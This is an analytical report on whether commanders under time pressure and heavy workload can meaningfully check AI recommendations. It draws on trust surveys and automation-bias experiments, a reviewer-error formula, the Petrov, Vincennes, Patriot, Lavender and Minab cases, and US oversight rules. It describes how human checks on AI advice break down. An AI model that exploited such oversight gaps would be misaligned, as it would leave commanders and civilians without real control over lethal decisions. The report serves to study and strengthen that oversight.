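The evidence on older officers is about the trust they report. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a described case to measure how much each one affects people's answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

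The officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. Trust was also lower for systems operated entirely by hand than for those with shared control, so more human control did not always raise trust. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust by about 0.31 at their highest level.

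Whether the AI was on the ground, in the air or in space made no meaningful difference. This is some reason to think that findings about trust from other parts of the military apply to space. But the officers were reading about imaginary systems whose precision was stated. A commander has to judge how accurate a real system is in the case at hand, and may misjudge it.

Stated trust is also a poor predictor of how someone will handle a particular recommendation. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An officer who feels this way could still approve the twentieth recommendation of a busy shift without reading it. Lushenko points out that the survey didn't reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

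*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with space operators about MACHINA, software that schedules observations for a worldwide network of telescopes. An operator sets a goal, such as keeping track of an object in geosynchronous orbit, and the software selects which telescope to point where, and when. The researchers interviewed seven or eight people (the paper gives both numbers), whose experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. Three of them were developing and testing the software.

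The operators wanted to know the reasons for the software's choice of schedule, its confidence level and the risks. They would not let it set priorities, because people may know about a political event or a change in the commander's intent that the software has no data on. One wanted a person to give final approval before any schedule ran. Another said the current system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap."

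To calibrate their reliance on the system, operators need to know about specific weaknesses like the one in the remark about swapped objects. Knowing about that weakness is more useful than a general feeling that the system is fairly trustworthy, because an operator can then accept most of its identifications and look again after a long gap.

Some of the operators' wishes could also make the AI's answers harder to check. Several wanted AI that needs fewer observations to be confident about an object. This would free telescopes for other work but leave a sceptical officer with less data to compare with the AI's answer. Operators may also want to see the software's reasons, but reading them takes time, as Price and colleagues found with their assistant.

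### When checking competes with other work

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment on this problem in 1993. Forty people used a flight simulation in half-hour sessions. They steered to keep a marker on target and managed the fuel, while software monitored the engine gauges for faults. Sometimes the software missed a fault, and the person was supposed to notice and correct it.

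Participants whose software was equally reliable throughout caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose software kept changing between high and low reliability caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the faults very well, whether or not the software's reliability changed.

The participants could therefore see the faults when they looked, but with two other tasks to do, they stopped looking often enough. A watch officer who is tracking one satellite and answering a superior's questions about another may neglect the software in the same way, especially if it has worked steadily all week. The participants weren't space operators, and reading a gauge is much simpler than assessing a course of action. But checking a plan takes more than a glance, so if anything it should suffer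 more from competing work.

Later research also supports the finding about steady performance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a problem for buyers of such software, because they want consistent accuracy.

Load can also lead people to ignore a machine. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who must review cyber alerts while tracking nearby ships and planning weapons use. Serious intrusions appear in the same list as out-of-date printer software, and some alerts never clear. After enough harmless alerts, the technician stops paying attention to the display.

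The technician is imaginary, but similar overload is familiar in civilian work. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which cyber-defence teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67 per cent of them and said that 83 per cent were false. On those figures, teams would have to find about 760 real alerts a day among some 3,700 false ones. Vectra sells security software, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but hospital staff report similar trouble with alarms.

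Conklin and colleagues think overloaded people may either ignore the display or approve whatever it suggests. They mention satellite operations as a setting where their ideas might apply. However, they present no experiment, so their paper doesn't show which reaction is more likely.

### Time pressure and recent AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that time pressure does not simply make people accept more bad advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Each time, half of the images came with a time limit. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

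An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that one genetic test requires. In about 7 per cent of AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. That figure is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. The same applies to the cadets' 3.9 per cent.

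The time limit didn't make these reversals more common. It did make them worse, in that the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates when they were short of time. Researchers often measure this movement as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20 per cent, the AI estimates 40 per cent and the expert settles on 32, the weight given to the advice is 12/20, or 0.6. Zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it fully. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure and a statistical model. In the model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. Its influence was greater under time pressure, but still slightly less than that of the expert's own estimate.

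The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from the time limit, so ignoring it would have been a mistake. More experienced experts relied on it less. The 7 per cent should be treated with caution because nobody repeated the task without AI. Experts are known to disagree widely on these estimates, so some would probably have crossed the 25 per cent line on a second attempt even without AI.

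Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* found much heavier reliance. Participants answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer and could choose to consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, as reported in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working without the chatbot got about 46 per cent right. People with access to it got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and about 31 per cent when it wasn't. Those who consulted it followed right advice more than 90 per cent of the time and wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time.

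A second experiment added time pressure, which changed people's baseline performance. Accurate AI made up for the effects of hurrying, while faulty AI still reduced accuracy. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which covers 1,372 people across three experiments, also reports that consulting the AI made people more confident even when they were wrong. This is a particular problem for a commander who judges from a staff officer's confidence whether somebody has checked the work.

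Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, compared with the West Point figure of 8 per cent, but the two experiments put people in very different positions. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and they could check it against a guide. Shaw and Nave's figure covers only people who chose to ask for help, many of whom may have had no answer of their own to defend. A commander who receives a finished list of courses of action also starts without an independent answer, which makes Shaw and Nave's result the more worrying comparison. However, their participants were answering puzzles, with no lives at stake.

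High stakes may not make people more careful, though. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deferred to wrong AI advice more often, although this was only a trend. People who took longer to decide rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Extra time apparently made them more willing to overrule the AI, but not necessarily better at telling when it was wrong. People may also take longer when they already doubt the advice, so the result doesn't prove that giving a commander more time would have this effect.

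Older research on time pressure conflicts too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. One plausible explanation is that load mainly makes people check less, so they fall back on whatever has usually worked. They would then accept advice from a system that has mostly been right and ignore one that has mostly raised false alarms. That would explain how the same overloaded officer could approve a bad course of action from one program and dismiss a real warning from another. This is only a hypothesis, and none of these experiments tested it on a space crew.

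### When does a human check make things worse?

Even a reviewer who catches most of a machine's mistakes can do more harm than good. Let a be the probability that the AI's advice is right, d the probability that the reviewer catches wrong advice, and f the probability that the reviewer wrongly overturns right advice. The probability that the team ends up with a wrong answer is

team error = (1 − a)(1 − d) + a × f

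The first part is wrong advice that the reviewer accepts, and the second is right advice that the reviewer overturns. The formula assumes that overturning wrong advice always yields the right answer and overturning right advice always yields a wrong one.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 95 per cent of them are right, so 500 are wrong. The reviewers in this table are invented.

| Reviewer | Catches wrong advice (d) | Overturns right advice (f) | Wrong advice let through | Right advice overturned | Team error |
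|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 500 | 0 | 5.00% |
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 50 | 95 | 1.45% |
| Overloaded | 30% | 1% | 350 | 95 | 4.45% |
| Suspicious | 60% | 5% | 200 | 475 | 6.75% |

The careful reviewer removes most of the machine's errors. The overloaded reviewer misses 70 per cent of the wrong advice, and the team does only slightly better than the machine alone. The suspicious reviewer catches twice as much wrong advice as the overloaded one, but the team does worse than the machine alone. This is because the suspicious reviewer also overturns 5 per cent of the right advice, and there are 19 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

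In general, review reduces errors only if

d / f > a / (1 − a)

If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one to improve on the machine's accuracy. At 99 per cent, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. As machines improve, it gets harder for a person to add anything by checking every recommendation, and there are fewer mistakes to learn from. An officer who reviewed 48 recommendations in a shift would see two or three wrong ones at 95 per cent accuracy, but only about one every two shifts at 99 per cent.

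In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected about 20 per cent of its wrong advice and a little under 10 per cent of its right advice, a ratio of slightly more than two. As a rough guide, reviewers with that ratio would improve on a machine's advice only if the machine was right no more than about two-thirds of the time. Trained officers working in their own field should do better, but no published study gives these two rejection rates for space operators, with or without heavy load.

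These calculations are easier to apply to aircraft identification than to planning. An aircraft is either friendly or an enemy, so rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. A commander who rejects a bad course of action still has to find a good one. If the careful reviewer in the table manages this only half the time, the team's error rate rises from 1.45 to 3.7 per cent. The formula can also exaggerate the harm of overturning a good plan, because the commander may choose another good one.

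Average accuracy can also mislead, because an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time overall might be right only 70 per cent of the time about an unfamiliar kind of approach. In those cases the suspicious reviewer, who did harm in the earlier example, would cut the error rate from 30 to 15.5 per cent. The same scepticism can be excessive for routine station-keeping but very useful when a satellite behaves in a way nobody has seen before. A commander would therefore need to tell routine cases from unfamiliar ones, which is hard to do under load.

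The formula also treats every error as equally bad. Compared with having no reviewer, the suspicious reviewer stops 300 wrong recommendations and overturns 475 right ones. That reviewer is worth having if letting a wrong recommendation through does at least 1.6 times as much harm as overturning a right one. It almost certainly does if the first mistake means missing an attack and the second means wasting some propellant on an unnecessary manoeuvre. If either mistake could start a conflict, there may be no agreed way to compare them.

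## What happened when commanders and crews under pressure had machine advice?

In 1983 a Soviet officer had to decide whether to pass on a missile warning that might be false. Passing on a false warning might help to start a nuclear war, while dismissing a true one would take away much of the half hour his country had to respond. This is the one well-known case from space operations, which include missile warning because it relies on satellites. The other cases come from a warship, an air defence battery and two bombing campaigns.

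### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that a missile had been launched from the United States, then reported four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack only after any missiles had risen above the radars' horizon, well into flight.

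Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he decided in about five minutes, with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He reported the alert as a false alarm because he reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the operators watching the satellites' pictures couldn't see a missile.

A calculation with invented numbers supports his distrust. Suppose the chance of an attack on any night was 1 in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real attack, about 99 in 100 alarms would be false. Most of a warning system's alarms will be false unless false alarms are rarer than the event it is meant to detect.

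Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was weaker. Soviet leaders at the time feared that the United States might open a war by firing a few missiles at them, and such an attack could have looked much like the one on his screens. An officer who applied the same rule in a different crisis could have been badly wrong.

The Soviet Union kept the incident secret until a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, disclosed it in the 1990s. According to later accounts, investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm. No official report is public, so the details of his reasoning come from interviews he gave years later. He had no launch authority and his superiors could have overruled him, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is hard to test.

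### The airliner and USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and controls weapons, recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told Captain Will Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed as it approached. Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

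Rear Adm. William Fogarty, who investigated for the US Navy, found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time Rogers was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and the ship was turning sharply at high speed because one of its guns had jammed. Fogarty concluded that this left Rogers very little time to check what his crew told him.

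The error about the code probably arose from how the equipment worked. A sailor had selected the area around Bandar Abbas to read the airliner's code and apparently left the selection there as the plane flew on, so he could have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty's report says that after somebody announced the military code, another crew member seems to have unconsciously distorted later data to fit an attack. It calls this "scenario fulfillment" and names stress and fixation on the task as likely contributors.

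The displays made the altitude easy to get wrong. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show it, so an operator had to compare successive readings on a small panel to work out whether it was rising. Later analysts have suggested that a change of track number added to the confusion. Aegis gave the airliner a new number during the flight, and the old one passed to an American military aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have been given information about the military aircraft. Oberauer's participants made the same kind of mistake with word lists, but here the software may have helped to cause it.

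Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This claim goes further than Fogarty's findings. Aegis held correct data on the aircraft's height and code, but people had to identify the aircraft from those data, and the crew seem to have misread them. Disbelieving a correct identification would require a different remedy from misreading the data.

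The nearby frigate USS Sides tracked the same airliner, and the frigate's captain judged the plane to be no threat. He wasn't directing a gun battle, which fits the idea that load impaired judgement on Vincennes. But the two captains also differed in temperament and in the reports their crews gave them, so this single comparison can't isolate the effect of load.

Fogarty found that no American had been negligent, a conclusion Iran rejected. The Navy was investigating itself, although its report openly describes the crew's mistakes. The report's finding that the machine's data were right was also convenient for the Navy, which had bought the machine.

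### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early in the Iraq war, on the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. D'Urso and Giosafatto cite this case, and the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its Board of Inquiry's findings in 2004.

Patriot's software compared each track's flight path and speed with stored criteria and classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles worldwide, and nobody had narrowed them to the ones Iraq might use. The battery's crew therefore believed a missile was coming at them. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

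Several independent checks had also failed. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had broken down without warning its crew. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had limited contact with headquarters and limited information about the wider air war.

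The Board noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. It also thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may not survive. The crew had little evidence that the classification was wrong, so it is doubtful that accepting it was a case of automation bias. The people who chose the criteria and the training had much longer to question their choices than the minute or so the crew had to decide.

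In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and counted nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been false. This is only an illustration, because Patriot batteries didn't track every sortie, but it shows why a system designed for heavy missile attack could be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying.

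On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the crew had kept its launchers on standby and then received an order to make them ready. The system was in automatic mode and fired without an order to engage. By changing one setting, perhaps without realising what would follow, the crew had gone from having to approve each launch to supervising a system that would fire unless they stopped it.

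### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli military had used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for it said that Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and that its list reached as many as 37,000 people. A check of a sample reportedly found that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

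The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. One said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and that he dealt with dozens of names a day.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 mistakes. Confirming that the target was male would catch a mistake only if a woman had been marked or had been using the phone in question. It would miss every man on the list who had no connection to an armed group.

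The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it didn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. That rule is relevant to who was responsible, but it doesn't show how long analysts spent on each target.

Kahn and colleagues think the first reports were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make the point in a footnote, citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, and say that the controversy is outside the scope of their paper. Their explanation and the officers' account could both be partly true, since a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate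 might also accept a 20-second check.

Human Rights Watch says in *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that it has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. This is evidence that such tools exist, but not of how long reviews took. Without an official inquiry or records of individual reviews, the 20-second figure remains a disputed claim by people who say they did the work.

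Even if the figure is right, it may be weak evidence about the limits of human attention. An officer who spends 20 seconds because superiors want more targets is following a policy, and might spend no longer even when well rested and with an hour free.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. The Pentagon put the total at 13,000 targets in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report relaying an article in The Atlantic.

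Maven's users can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same software. Much of the work it saves is data collection. Drew Cukor, who first directed the programme, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time putting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of an Iraq-war targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 staff. CSIS says the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but a staff of 20 has far fewer people to notice a mistake.

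Large language models do some of this work. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped rank targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. In CSIS's somewhat different account, such models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns among detections and help develop courses of action. Much of the public information about Claude's use in the war comes from press reports, so its exact contribution to any one strike is unclear.

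Adm. Brad Cooper, head of the U.S. Central Command headquarters that ran the campaign, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement doesn't show how long they had to decide or how many proposed targets they rejected.

The strike totals give only a rough bound on the time available to approve each target. At 300 to 500 targets a day, 13,000 targets would take 26 to 43 days. One person approving them all in sequence, around the clock, would have 2.9 to 4.8 minutes for each, or less than a minute and a half at the first day's rate of 1,000.

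But no one person did this. Authority is spread over many people, and staff had prepared at least part of the first day's list before the war began. With 21 approvers working 12-hour shifts, each of 500 daily targets could have had half an hour of one person's time. The bound therefore doesn't measure anyone's actual workload. It also leaves out the delays that build up when targets arrive in bursts, as the queue calculation showed. It does show that we can't tell from the strike totals alone whether the approvals were careful.

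The number of mistakes depends more on the total number of targets. If 99.9 per cent of 13,000 targets were correct, 13 would still be wrong, so a review process with a very high accuracy rate could still let through a disastrous mistake.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other reports put the toll at 168 or above 170.

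The building stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. By the time of the attack, walls had separated it from the base for about a decade. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Its main sources are unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times) and stories in several other outlets credit the same findings to Bloomberg, so they are not independent confirmation.

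According to those officials, military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists, but much of that work now took several minutes.

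The officials said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why. If the account is right, this was the omission form of automation bias, because the personnel took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Unlike the Starlink operator in 2019, they had contrary evidence available, because recent images of Minab showed a playground.

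Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. That may correctly describe its contract. After the strike, though, the company added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some. This should help, but it also gives staff more reason to expect the software to warn them and to stop checking for themselves.

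The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and no one from these teams reviewed the school before the attack. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have led anyone to doubt the site.

Time pressure is part of this explanation, since the order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the period for finalising targets. But the database had already been wrong for years, and the rush may have removed the last chances to find the mistake. A longer review would have helped only if the reviewers had looked at new images or found the 2019 note.

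### What investigators have and haven't shown about AI

Early reports blamed people. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans had given Maven outdated data, according to Military Times. That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it.

Software plays a larger part in the later account, but that account does not show that an AI model chose the school. The Los Angeles Times reports that the site "emerged" as a recommended target after staff had put it into Maven. EconoTimes, summarising Bloomberg, says more directly that Maven included it among the recommended sites. In either version, a person could have selected the school from a sorted list, or a ranking program could have moved it up that list. The false classification was already in the records in both versions.

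Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had played any part in targeting in the Iran war, but that she needed to know for a fact, according to *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA24. Her statement is hard to reconcile with CSIS's account of the campaign, though it may fairly reflect how little the Pentagon has officially confirmed about this strike.

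On 16 September 2026 the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses doubted that human approval guaranteed control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), names five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented Centcom or Palantir, so the hearing was a better source of arguments about AI targeting than of new facts about Minab.

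The next day, a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. News reports differ on the exact charge. EconoTimes quotes a finding that the United States made a civilian object the object of an attack, while Hindustan Times quotes one about indiscriminate attacks and applies it to two strikes. The mission also said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. That legal standard applies whether the failure was a person's or a program's.

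The Pentagon's own inquiry began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, and even if he was right, it would show little about how well that person could check the target. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru reported that officials had still given no cause for the strike.

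A second incident has drawn attention in Congress. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators wrote to ask inspectors general to examine both Minab and an interdiction that US forces called off. The senators cited public reports that false information, possibly invented by AI, had entered intelligence distributed by Special Operations Command Pacific. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* covers a letter from two House members about what appears to be the same incident. They said the military had prepared to intercept a misidentified ship and could have started a war with China.

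Neither letter establishes that AI caused the mistake. If it did, it would be useful to know who or what stopped the operation in time. The case would be evidence that human review can work under pressure if a staff officer checked the original intelligence, but not if a ship happened to change course.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

The cases differ in whether the machine was right, which way people erred and how much anyone can verify.

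| Case | Machine's output | Time for the decision | What people did | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Wrong: reported five missiles | About five minutes | Rejected it, correctly | His own interviews; no published inquiry |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Right: recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Misread or overlooked it, and fired | US Navy inquiry |
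| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Wrong: classed an aircraft as a missile | About one minute | Accepted it, and fired | British Board of Inquiry |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Reportedly wrong for about one name in ten | Reportedly 20 seconds a name | Reportedly approved most names with little checking | Unnamed officers; the Israeli military disputes it |
| Minab, 2026 | Carried a false record that staff had supplied | Unknown for the approval; list preparation reportedly took minutes | Attacked the school | Unnamed officials; the inquiry is unpublished |

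People under pressure trusted a machine too much in the Patriot case, and apparently in Minab. The Vincennes crew gave too little weight to correct data. Petrov, also under pressure, was right to distrust the machine. Learning only from Petrov would make a commander too ready to dismiss warnings, while a commander who had learned only from Vincennes might have trusted the machine and fired on the Tornado.

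In most of these cases people acted on what they already expected. Petrov expected a real attack to be much larger, the crew of Vincennes expected to be attacked, and the Patriot crew had learned to expect the system to be right. This resembles the suggestion that overloaded people fall back on whatever has usually worked. But it is easy to find an expectation that fits once the outcome is known. Of the published inquiries, only Fogarty's names stress as a likely cause of the error, and nobody measured these people's stress or fatigue at the time.

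The cases are also famous because of how they ended. In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that, over 18 months, the American missile-warning system had produced about 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to assess whether they might indicate an attack, or roughly one every four days. People dismissed all of them, and nearly all are now forgotten. Studying only the famous alarms would therefore miss most of the occasions when people successfully checked a machine.

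Failures that went unnoticed are also missing. An officer who rejects a good course of action and then succeeds with a worse one may never learn of the mistake, and a wrongly chosen target attracts no inquiry if the building is empty. To find out how often load leads people to trust a machine wrongly, researchers would also need records of ordinary decisions, including the advice people rejected and whether it was right. Missile warning could supply some of these records, because people can check whether a missile arrived. Judgements about a foreign satellite's intent would supply far fewer, because few are ever confirmed.

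## What do the rules on human oversight demand of a commander?

The UN mission judged the Minab strike against a duty to verify targets, which applies whether or not a commander uses AI. Among the newer rules, the main US directive on autonomy and the UN talks in Geneva cover only weapon systems, not software that recommends actions to a commander. Several other rules cover such advice but give little detail on how carefully the commander must check it.

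### What a real check takes

Human oversight is the ability of a responsible person to understand, question and stop what an AI system recommends or does. Suppose that in the earlier example the software classes the approaching foreign satellite as an attacker and recommends jamming its control link. The commander needs five things to oversee that recommendation:

- time to finish checking before the satellite arrives
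- information to compare with the software's answer, such as the raw tracking data
- the competence to see that those data would also fit a broken thruster
- the authority to refuse, without paying for it later
- enough spare mental capacity to think about this satellite and not only the other two on the screen

A check can fail if any one of the five conditions is missing. If each were present 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be present only 59 per cent of the time. In practice, a burst of warnings reduces time and mental capacity together, so failures would cluster during those bursts.

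Having time to review a plan is easy to confuse with having the spare capacity to review it well. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people could spot the faults that the software missed, but they didn't look often enough because they had two other tasks to do. Similarly, an officer who has slept five hours a night for two weeks may have an hour to review a plan and still miss the mistake in it.

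### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper which argued that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. Judgement here means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why a weapon is used, rather than manual control of it. There is a good case for this flexibility, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles leaves no time for lengthy deliberation, but it also makes the standard hard to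 break.

The directive is more specific about information and competence. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's state, and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained and make sure that commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

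None of this applies to planning software such as Maven or the Kronos tools, because they are not weapons. The Pentagon classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected, and such a weapon doesn't need the special approval by senior officials that most autonomous weapons do. The definition doesn't specify how the operator must select the target, so on a plain reading, an officer who accepts a machine's suggested target after 20 seconds has selected it.

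The directive applies differently to the three ways of responding to the foreign satellite. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover moving the threatened satellite, even if software does so without being told to. A jammer that picked its own targets would probably count as a weapon, but it wouldn't need senior approval if it used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An interceptor that picked its own targets would normally need senior approval twice, before development and before fielding. Supervised systems that defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles" are an exception, but the directive's main provisions don't make clear whether a satellite is such a vehicle.

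*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new text appears to be public. Congress may see the revision before the public does, since the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

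### Rules that reach AI advice

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles cover all AI, including planning software. They require personnel to use appropriate judgement and care, to understand the technology, and to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. A 2021 memo added six "responsible AI" tenets, including real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said that these tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction.

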